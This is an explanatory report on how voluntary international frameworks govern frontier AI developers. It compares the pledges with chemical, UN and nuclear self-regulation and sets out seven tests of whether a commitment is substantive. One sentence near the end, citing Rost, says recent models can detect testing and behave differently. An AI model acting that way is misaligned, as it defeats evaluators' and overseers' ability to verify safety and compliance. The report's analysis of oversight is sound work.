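# Corporate Governance of Frontier AI Developers under Voluntary International Frameworks

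## What do the voluntary frameworks ask of AI companies?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual examples, but Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu have also signed pledges on frontier AI. Since 2023, governments have invited these companies to join voluntary frameworks, which are codes, pledges and reporting schemes that carry no penalties of their own. A company that has publicly agreed to a framework is called a signatory.

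Corporate governance here means the arrangements that determine who in a company decides whether to train or release a model, who checks that decision, and who is accountable for the result. Company law covers some of this by making directors accountable to shareholders and requiring financial audits. But it gives a board little guidance on what to do when a test shows that an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon.

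In 2023 governments mostly chose voluntary codes over legislation, citing speed, though some legislated later. That November, ministers and company heads met at Bletchley Park in England for the first in a series of international AI summits. They expected considerably more powerful models within a year and saw a "narrow window" for action, in the words of the UK government's policy paper on the meeting. Legislation was slower. Lawmakers were still negotiating the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021.

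Geography also mattered because most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States. Any other government that wants to influence them needs either American cooperation or the power to shut them out of its market. The US government has been more willing to cooperate when agreements are non-binding. Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, interpreted the American endorsement of a declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 as a sign that the United States may support non-binding cooperation even while it opposes formal global governance of AI.

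Signing a voluntary framework requires little of a company at first, and how much it requires later depends a good deal on the verbs. If a company says it "will" publish a report, or "commits" to publishing one, and then doesn't, outsiders can show that it broke its promise. "Should" is weaker, and if a code only "encourages" a company to do something, the company can decline without breaking its word. The phrase "as appropriate" can negate even a strong verb, because the company usually decides what is appropriate.

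### The White House commitments of July 2023

Seven companies made the first set of promises at the White House on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies made eight commitments. They promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as a malicious user would, covering biological, cyber and other risks. They also promised to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments. They would protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run the model, and reward outsiders who find flaws. The other four commitments were to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images,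 report publicly what models can and cannot do, prioritise research on societal risks, and build systems that address society's greatest challenges.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. The fuller wording of the public reporting item commits the companies to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope, and an outsider can see whether a report exists. The promises to "work toward" information sharing and "prioritize" research are harder to check, because the first has no end point and the second specifies no amount of money or staff.

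The phrase "within scope" limits these commitments, however. Those that concern particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which the document illustrates with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2. When the companies signed, the model-specific commitments therefore covered none of the products they had already released. The companies also said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

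The eight commitments contain almost nothing about governance in the sense above. The companies promised to guard against insiders stealing model weights, but they did not promise to make any board, committee or officer responsible for the other commitments. They also did not specify any red-team result that would stop a release.

### The Hiroshima Code of Conduct

On 30 October 2023, the day President Biden signed an executive order on AI, the G7 countries agreed a set of guiding principles and a voluntary code for developers, as ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported. Both came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 had started under Japan's presidency. The full title of the code is the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems. Its eleven actions, in shortened form, are these:

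1. Take appropriate measures to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, before and after release.
2. Identify and mitigate vulnerabilities after release and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse.
3. Publicly report capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.
4. Work towards responsible information sharing and the reporting of incidents among companies, governments, civil society and academia.
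5. Develop, implement and disclose policies on AI governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insider threats.
7. Deploy ways to authenticate content and trace its origin, such as watermarks, where technically feasible.
8. Prioritise research and investment that reduce societal, safety and security risks.
9. Prioritise systems that address the world's greatest challenges, such as climate, health and education.
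10. Advance international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
11. Apply appropriate measures to input data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Much of this repeats the White House list. The main addition is the fifth action, under which companies "should" set up accountability and governance processes, train staff in their duties and keep their risk policies up to date. This means an international text on frontier AI now covers how developers organise themselves internally. The fifth action does not specify details, so a company could satisfy it with a risk committee of the board, or with a two-page policy and an online course.

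The G7 code also mentions incidents explicitly, but in soft terms. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits; a near miss could have caused harm but did not. The code asks companies to deal with incidents "where appropriate" and to "work towards" reporting them. The explanatory text under the second action only encourages companies to keep appropriate documentation of incidents that others report. A company can therefore keep no records without departing from the code, and outsiders then cannot establish what went wrong or how often. The G7 also set no deadline for reporting incidents and did not define which events should be reported.

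The code has no signing procedure. The G7 leaders called on companies to commit to applying it, and the closest thing to a list of adherents is the group of companies that have since answered a reporting questionnaire run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

### The Seoul commitments

At the second summit, in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to. Nine were American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI). The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), dates from 21 May 2024 and records that 01.AI, Magic,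 MiniMax and Nvidia had joined by 7 February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the commitments. It opens with a list of eight "current best practices" that match the White House commitments almost phrase for phrase. The companies added a duty to publish, by the next summit in France (held in February 2025), a safety framework focused on severe risks. A frontier safety framework is a company's own published policy on how it tests models for such risks and what it does when it finds them. The rest of the text contains eight numbered commitments under three outcomes.

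Five of the eight commitments serve the first outcome, that companies effectively identify, assess and manage risks. They centre on thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a company says it will add safeguards, delay or stop. Safeguards are technical or organisational measures that lower a risk, such as access limits or monitoring. For example, a company might decide that it would be intolerable for a model to give an untrained person substantial help towards a biological weapon. Before release, it assesses how close the model comes to that threshold. If the model reaches it, the company applies the safeguards and follows the process it has already written down, and it continues only if the remaining risk falls below the threshold. If no safeguard achieves that, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

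That is a strong sentence, and the only one in the document with "commit" as its verb. But it depends on the companies' own judgements. Companies choose the thresholds, run the tests, and may go ahead "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". A company that sets its threshold high enough, or judges its safeguards effective enough, would never have to stop.

Outside parties could correct for this, but the commitments are worded most loosely where they involve outside parties. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times. One instance qualifies risk assessment before and during training, while assessment before release has no such qualifier. The other three apply where someone outside the company might look at the evidence or influence the rules: the use of internal and external evaluations, the role of home governments in defining thresholds, and the sharing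 with trusted actors of details too sensitive to publish.

The second outcome is accountability. Its single commitment is to adhere to the first five commitments, including by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". This is firmer than the Hiroshima wording because the companies say they "will" do so. But they named no particular role, so an independent safety committee with a veto would satisfy the clause, and a product manager with a small budget might too.

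Under the third outcome, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they implement the preceding commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They also promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risks and in checking whether the company follows its framework. Because of the words "if at all", a company that involves no outsiders can keep this promise by saying so.

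Two other features limit what outsiders can hold signatories to. The companies reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops if they explain why publicly, so a company can move a threshold and still comply. Signatories also have no duty to report incidents to anyone. The closest commitment, carried over from 2023, is to encourage third parties to find and report flaws.

Still, the promises in the Seoul text are easier for others to check than earlier ones. The text sets a deadline for companies to publish a framework, so anyone can see whether they did. The companies also agreed that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold. Critics can compare a published framework with the company's later conduct, which a promise to prioritise research did not allow.

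### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, which apply whether or not they sign. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

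That chapter contains ten commitments. Signatories commit to adopt a safety and security framework, then to identify systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. They must do this for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The other six commitments cover safety measures, security measures, a report on each model, the allocation of responsibility, serious incidents, and documentation.

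The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice closely resembles the Seoul commitments, including the requirement that companies write a safety framework and set risk limits in advance, but its wording is much stricter. Each commitment begins "Signatories commit to", and the measures beneath it are mostly written as things signatories "will" do. Signatories will proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The company still decides this itself, as it does under the Seoul text, but it must justify the decision in a report to the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, when it puts the model on the market.

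The code's provisions on internal governance go well beyond those of the earlier texts. Signatories divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code's examples of who might hold these roles include a risk or audit committee of the board for oversight, senior managers for ownership, and a head of internal audit for assurance. Internal audit is a team inside the company, independent of those who build and release models, that checks whether controls work. A company may organise itself differently if it covers the same functions.

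Signatories to the code report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The first report is due within two days if a model is involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material. Their websites could therefore omit most of what they do under the code.

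The Commission's first list of signatories, dated 1 August 2025, had more than two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest, particularly the copyright provisions. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta had accepted both the White House and the Seoul commitments, but the code sets more precise duties than either and has a regulator overseeing it. One decision by one company proves little, but it suggests that companies sign more readily when the wording is loose.

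### New Delhi and Dumfries House

In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the research centre Carnegie India, Singh describes how the summit series had moved from the existential risks discussed at Bletchley Park to the practical impact of AI by the time it reached New Delhi in February 2026. The company pledges made that week fit this description. Fortune (2026) reported that the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments and that leading frontier companies endorsed them alongside Indian ones. The two commitments are voluntary.

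The first New Delhi commitment is to advance understanding of how people use AI in practice, to inform policy on jobs and other matters. According to LatestLY, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of "anonymised and aggregated insights". The second is to evaluate models in more languages and in local contexts, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, which named Sarvam and Soket among the Indian participants. Both may well be useful, but neither involves thresholds, lines of responsibility or incidents, so they add nothing to the 2023 and 2024 promises on severe risk.

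The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 also address frontier AI, but in much more general language. King Charles III had gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House, his Scottish estate, in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the participants included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as from government, universities and charities.

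Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings. The first presents AI as an engine of human progress, and the second describes prudence at the frontier as "common sense". Under the headings that follow, AI must serve people and the environment, power carries responsibility, human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate", and the principles cover both physical and digital uses of AI. Developers should build in safety, honesty and transparency from the start, and people should share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly. The last two headings concern fulfilling work and education.

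Some of the text beneath the headings is more specific. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quoted the sentence "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), relaying the Guardian, described a passage on absolute limits for biological weapons, autonomous replication and attacks on critical systems. Those limits would need international agreement, so the companies did not adopt them by endorsing the principles.

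It is unclear whether the companies signed the principles or how far the principles bind them. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the firms signatories, citing the BBC, and says it is unclear how binding the principles are. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the five-page document has no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. Faisal writes for a minor outlet, but his account is more consistent with Ditchley's own description of people who worked on the text, so "participants" is the safer word. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), Ditchley's stated aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to frame values and limits for judging choices.

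Loose wording also makes it easy to read the principles as asking for more than they do. *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, says the principles require humans to always be in control of the technology. The heading on ultimate stakes concerns accountability, which differs from control because a company can be held accountable for a system it failed to control.

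### The texts compared

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House, Seoul and EU texts, and people from all five joined the Dumfries House talks. Participation is much lower among other developers. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, is not among the twenty companies that signed the Seoul text. The table leaves out the White House Accord of September 2026, a separate American pledge on internal controls and outside auditors.

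| Text | Internal governance | Risk management | Incidents | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Protection against insider threats only | "Commit" to internal and external red-teaming; no thresholds | "Work toward" sharing information on risks; rewards for outsiders who find flaws | A report on each significant new release within scope |
| Hiroshima Code (October 2023) | Companies "should" set up accountability and governance processes | "Appropriate measures" throughout a system's life; no thresholds | "Work towards" reporting; encouragement to keep records | Capabilities, limitations and uses; governance and risk policies |
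| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Companies "will" assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Thresholds that each company sets; "commit not to develop or deploy" if safeguards fail | No reporting duty | A published safety framework; exceptions for risk and commercial secrets |
| EU Code, safety and security chapter (July 2025) | Signatories "commit" to allocate oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance | Acceptance criteria set in advance; signatories "will" proceed only if they find the risk acceptable | First report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days | Summaries where necessary; fuller reports go to the AI Office |
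| New Delhi commitments (February 2026) | None | Evaluations across languages and contexts; nothing on severe risk | None | Anonymised, aggregated insights into use |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Human accountability as a principle; press accounts mention no body or officer | "Prudence at the frontier"; absolute limits await international agreement | Developers and deployers "should" share responsibility for foreseeable harms; press accounts mention no reporting duty | Transparency "by design"; press accounts mention no required report |

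## What separates a substantive commitment from a signal of compliance?

A substantive commitment leads a company to act differently than it otherwise would. A signal of compliance is a statement or report that presents the company as compliant whether or not its conduct has changed. Suppose two developers publish near-identical policies that promise tests for biological-weapons risk before each release. The first hired a team because of the policy and held back a product for a month, while the second described tests it was already running. The second developer hasn't lied, and its tests may be excellent, but its commitment changed nothing. A reader couldn't tell the two developers apart from their policies alone.

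Chemical makers, nuclear operators and multinational companies made voluntary promises long before AI developers did, and researchers have measured what followed.

### Why companies make promises that nobody requires

Companies usually make voluntary commitments to protect their reputation, which they partly share with others in their industry. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, described how this worked for American chemical makers after the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls showed that people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A competitor's accident therefore hurt even well-run companies, which could do little about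 it alone. In October 1989, the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt.

Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, treat an industry's shared reputation as a commons that any one firm can spoil for the rest. They found that the harm one chemical firm's accident did to other firms grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up its new institution. Nash, in a volume from the US National Academies, observed that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments consider untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. AI developers face a similar problem, since a disaster involving one company's model would probably bring restrictions on all of them.

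Some buyers use a supplier's membership of a voluntary programme to guess how open it will be about its problems, a practice that Kayser, Toffel and Maxwell (2013) studied. Some investment funds reward companies that adopt industry standards. Membership is also a signal to staff, particularly in AI, where a researcher who distrusts an employer can often find another job quickly. After an accident, a company can also cite its membership to argue that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent.

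Companies may also hope that joining a voluntary scheme will head off a compulsory one. *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints* (Thrall, 2021) lists this among the reasons for joining. They may also hope to shape the law that eventually arrives. The EU code's close resemblance to the Seoul commitments suggests that this second hope is realistic, because officials can copy practices that companies adopt early.

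Companies can satisfy most of these motives by being seen as members, and some of the motives are strongest in companies with the worst records. King and Lenox found that Responsible Care members tended to be larger and better known than other chemical firms, but also to pollute more for their size and line of business. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three resulting problems. Bad performers join to hide among good ones (adverse selection), members reduce their effort after joining (moral hazard), and some companies benefit from the industry's better reputation while others pay to improve it (free riding).

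### Decoupling and symbolic compliance

In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations adopt formal structures because the people they depend on expect them. Daily work may carry on much as before. A school can employ certified teachers and publish a curriculum while hardly anyone inspects what happens in its classrooms. Researchers call this gap between formal policy and daily practice decoupling. It can occur without dishonesty, as when a board sincerely approves a safety policy and never learns that the engineers found it unworkable.

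Lauren Edelman applied a similar idea to law. American civil rights statutes banned employment discrimination but gave little detail on how companies should comply. Employers responded by creating anti-discrimination offices, written rules and grievance procedures, which showed attention to the law whether or not they changed who got hired. Over time, courts and others began to treat these structures as evidence of compliance. Her account of symbolic compliance applies fairly well to phrases such as the Hiroshima Code's "appropriate measures", because the companies that write the first policies help decide what everyone else will regard as appropriate.

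A common code can even leave outsiders knowing less than before. Without one, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, which helps outsiders tell which companies are serious. King and Lenox call a shared standard a potential "smoke screen" because it makes the companies look alike.

### When a promise carries information

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence used education to explain how a demanding action can reveal something that words can't. If a degree takes less effort for able applicants than for less able ones, employers can learn about ability from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful. A degree that was equally hard for everyone wouldn't help employers tell applicants apart.

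To apply this to a safety promise, suppose that being trusted is worth $10 million to a company. Suppose also that a real safeguard costs a careful company $4 million, because it already has the staff and habits, and a careless company $15 million, because it would have to rebuild its product. A report describing safeguards would cost either company $1 million.

| Action | Careful company | Careless company | What an outsider learns |
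|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the safeguard | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 15 = −5 | A company with the safeguard is careful |
| Publish a report that nobody checks | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Nothing, because both publish |
| Publish a false report that outsiders catch with probability *p*, at a loss of 30 | Does not arise | 9 − 30*p* | A report suggests care once *p* exceeds 0.3 |

The careless company stays silent when 9 − 30*p* is below zero, which means *p* is above 0.3. This threshold depends heavily on the penalty. If a company caught in a false report loses only the trust it had gained, worth 10, outsiders must catch more than 90% of false reports to deter the company. If they catch 5%, the loss must exceed 180.

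Readers who understand this will discount unchecked reports, but companies will still publish them. Suppose readers believe that half of all companies are careful, so a report earns only half the trust, worth 5. A company still gains by publishing, because a report costs 1 and silence now looks suspicious. Companies therefore publish many reports from which readers learn very little.

The safeguard in the example is both a substantive commitment and a signal, since the careful company pays 4 only to earn the 10. But this depends on the cost staying below 10. If competition raises it to 12, say because the safeguard now means releasing a model after its rivals, the careful company drops the safeguard too. The fact that a company kept a promise when doing so cost little is therefore weak evidence about what it will do later.

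Some evidence suggests that audiences respond to actions that take effort and that outsiders check. IESE Insight summarises work by Berrone and co-authors, who used more than 1,500 *Wall Street Journal* articles about 325 firms to rank five kinds of environmental action by how strongly they affected a company's legitimacy. Environmental patents, which require research and approval by an outside examiner, ranked first.

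### Responsible Care

Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Almost all of these practices described what a company should do internally, and none set a required result. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the results, signed by the chief executive, to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

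King and Lenox tested whether the programme cut pollution, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to a federal database. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms belonged to the programme. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production, and tracked how each firm's score changed from year to year.

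Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant in a stricter model that compared each company with its own past record, though that estimate relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme made members worse, though more confident that it had not made them better. They also noted that members may simply have reported their emissions more accurately. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so a member could truthfully have reported large reductions since joining even if the programme had no effect.

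Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found a different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, which examined 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. To account for companies choosing whether to join, they used variation in pollution-related regulatory pressure, which affected whether a firm joined but, they argued, not whether its plants had accidents. They estimated that participation prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The first estimate is more than four times the second, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but both estimates show that participation reduced accidents.

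A voluntary code might reduce accidents but not pollution, probably because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. If so, such codes work best where they help companies do what already serves their interests. Some AI safeguards fit this description. For example, protecting model weights from theft preserves a company's most valuable asset. Holding back a profitable model because it might help a stranger build a weapon is closer to the pollution case.

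### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000 to get companies to follow principles on human rights, labour and the environment, and later added corruption. By 2020 it had more than 10,000 members. A company joins with a letter from its chief executive and then files an annual progress report that the UN does not verify. John Ruggie, who designed the scheme, intended it as a forum where companies learn from each other.

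*"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash 2014) followed 2,950 publicly traded US firms from 2000 to 2010, 42 of which were members of the UN Global Compact. It used commercial ratings that list a company's "strengths" and "concerns" separately. Strengths were mostly cheap to acquire. A firm could earn credit under clean energy, for example, partly by acknowledging that climate change affected its operations. Concerns, such as hazardous waste, heavy emissions and labour controversies, were expensive to fix. The study compared the change in each member's ratings after it joined with the change among non-members over the same years.

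Members of the UN programme gained about 1.5 standard deviations more in strengths than non-members, but also about 0.7 more in concerns, which means that they improved on the cheap items and got worse on the expensive ones. This pattern is consistent with decoupling. But 42 companies is a small group, and joining the programme may attract scrutiny that turns up more problems. Berliner and Prakash tried to correct for scrutiny and for companies' reasons for joining, and most of their models showed the same pattern. In one model that counted ratings and compared each firm with itself over time, the gain in strengths was not statistically significant.

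Ownership seems to affect whether a voluntary commitment changes a company's behaviour. Jun Li and Andrew Wu, in *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?*, counted harmful incidents at companies around the world from 2007 to 2015. Privately held firms had significantly fewer incidents after joining the UN Global Compact, but listed firms did not. Kosdrosky (2017), summarising the work for the University of Michigan, reports that the two researchers blamed short-term market pressure, with an exception for listed firms with consumer-facing brands. The finding may not extend to private AI developers, because they face intense pressure from competitors and funders, the same kind of pressure the researchers thought private firms escaped.

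Thrall came to a more favourable view of the Compact by measuring a different outcome, whether large multinationals replied publicly when campaigners, unions or communities accused them of abuses. Members were 14.6 percentage points more likely to reply, with an uncertainty range of 5.2 to 24 points. The difference persisted when he compared members and non-members named in the same complaint. A public reply puts the company's account on record, where critics can contest it, and carries some risk for the company. But replying doesn't itself improve conditions in a factory, and Thrall also found that members commonly mentioned their UN ties in replies where those ties were irrelevant to the accusation.

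### Peer review among nuclear operators

US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect members' plants and compare their performance. Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book King and Lenox cite, judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He relied on a detailed history of one industry, without a comparison group, so his evidence can't show how much of the improvement came from peer review.

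Unlike Responsible Care, the nuclear institute's arrangement covered few companies, and regulation limited the competition between them. The institute also had the federal regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission. The commission then did its own inspection each time, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers could therefore temporarily lose all income from its plant.

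Frontier AI also has few leading companies, which should make peer pressure easier. But they compete fiercely, and the Seoul text gives no regulator the power to shut anything down. The nuclear arrangement is unusual in any case. According to figures Thrall cites, only 13% of joint initiatives between companies and public bodies have an established way to monitor members, and 8% can enforce their rules.

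### Can a symbolic commitment become real?

Defenders of voluntary schemes reply that these criticisms are premature. Even if a company hires a safety team for show, the team's members may take the job seriously. Managers who meet regularly with counterparts from better-run companies pick up their methods and may feel embarrassed by a poor record. Critics can also hold a published promise against the company that made it.

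The accident results are the best support for this reply because they cover years when Responsible Care did not require outside checks. From 2005, the programme required members to obtain third-party certification. King has claimed some credit for the programme's reform, writing in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped it achieve its promise.

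It is much less clear whether certification reduced accidents or pollution at the plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 facilities inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Members may have already made the easy improvements, or certifiers may have checked paperwork more than equipment. Berliner and Prakash cite a 2013 paper reporting that members began to pollute less than non-members once certification started, but not every analysis has confirmed that result.

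The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports nearly 1,200 facilities under third-party audit, a 45% cut in sulphur oxide emissions since 2017 and a 2% rise in hazardous air pollutants. Without figures for non-members, a reader can't tell what Responsible Care contributed to any of these.

So the reply is partly right, with two large conditions, time and information. Responsible Care took sixteen years from its launch to make certification compulsory, and frontier models change substantially within a year. King and Lenox could expose the programme's weakness only because federal law required plants to report their emissions whether or not they were members. They noted that a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many other industries. A critic of an AI developer usually has to start from what the developer chose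 to publish.

### Seven tests of a commitment

Seven questions follow from this evidence. They apply to a single promise, since one company's policy can contain both strong and empty ones.

1. **Can the promise be broken?** "Ongoing reduction" without an amount is nearly impossible to violate. A usable promise describes some conduct that would count as failure.
2. **Does it govern a decision?** Global Compact members did better on having policies than on fixing problems. A promise has more force if it determines whether a company trains a model, releases it or spends money on it.
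3. **Does someone with authority hold it?** Decoupling is easy when the person responsible for a policy can't overrule the people who ignore it. The promise needs an owner who can say no to a product team.
4. **Can a stranger check it?** In the worked example, a report became informative only when outsiders had a good enough chance of catching a false one. King and Lenox concluded that overseers must be both outsiders and well informed.
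5. **Did conduct change?** This needs a comparison with what the company would otherwise have done. Chemical emissions fell by nearly half, but members' emissions fell no faster than other companies'.
6. **Who may amend it?** A company that can loosen a promise just before breaking it will never be caught breaking it. Advance notice, or someone else's consent, makes this harder.
7. **Are failures disclosed?** The penalty for a broken promise depends on other people finding out. A company that reports only its successes leaves them to rely on leaks and luck.

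The seven criteria are not equally important. A company can satisfy the first two just by drafting carefully. A commitment is substantive if it changes what the company does, so a private rule that a board strictly enforces would qualify even if no outsider knew of it. But outsiders would have no reason to believe in such a rule, which is why checking and disclosure matter so much to them.

The list also overlaps with a standard account of accountability. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) takes three conditions from Mark Bovens: others can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. The seven tests mostly concern the first condition, since a promise can meet all of them and still carry no penalty. Rost compared six ways of governing AI and rated voluntary commitments by frontier companies the weakest in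 institutional design. He acknowledges that his ratings are one person's judgement.

### The Seoul promise under the tests

The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below their thresholds. This is the strongest promise in the voluntary texts of 2023 and 2024, so it is a fair case for applying the tests.

A company would plainly violate this promise if it released a model that its own assessment had put above the threshold. The text, in the copy held by AGORA, adds that companies should explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. Following this advice makes violations easier to identify. But a company may also define thresholds using "implemented safeguards" or "deployment contexts", so its threshold could change with the product. The promise is therefore substantive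 in principle, but how substantive depends on each company's drafting.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments commit companies not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds. This promise governs one of the most expensive decisions a developer makes. The deployment half is easier to carry out than the development half, because to stop developing a dangerous model in time, a company must test it during training, and the companies agreed to do that only "as appropriate". But the text doesn't define deployment, so a company could give thousands of its own employees access to a model above the threshold and maintain that it had deployed nothing.

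The duty to assign roles does little to ensure authority, because it doesn't require anyone who holds a role to have the power to stop a model. A signatory could give the role to someone whose objections the chief executive is free to ignore.

Outsiders can check very little. They can read the published threshold and see that a model is on sale, but they also need to know the risk that remained after safeguards, which the company estimates itself and may keep confidential. Compliance is also hard to see, because a decision not to build a model leaves no public trace. Even full access might not be enough, because, as Rost points out, recent models can detect when someone is testing them and behave differently. In the worked example, the chance of catching a false claim of compliance could easily be below 0.3, and the promise itself sets no penalty for being caught. A careless company would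 then have as much reason to sign as a careful one, so a signature alone is little evidence of which kind of company signed.

The signatories' right to change their approaches covers paragraphs I to VIII of the text, and the promise not to develop or deploy is in paragraph IV. A company can therefore revise how it applies even this promise without anyone's consent. The duty to give reasons publicly has some value because it creates a record that critics can quote. But it doesn't require advance notice, so a company could announce the change on the day it releases the model.

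The companies also did not specifically promise to disclose breaches. Their general promise of transparency might cover breaches, but each company decides for itself whether the exceptions for risk and commercial secrets apply, and it does so when it has the most to lose from publishing.

The text of a commitment can't show whether a company acts on it. A comparison like King and Lenox's would need a common measure of risk and a large group of similar companies that hadn't signed. Frontier AI has no such measure, and most of the leading developers signed, so the evidence has to come from individual decisions. The most persuasive evidence would be a case in which a company's tests put a model above a threshold it had already published, and the company gave up revenue by delaying or abandoning the model while a competitor went ahead. A company's statement that it has never reached a threshold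 is weaker evidence, even if true, because the company may have been cautious, been lucky, or set the threshold too high to reach.

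## How do companies turn commitments into rules for their models?

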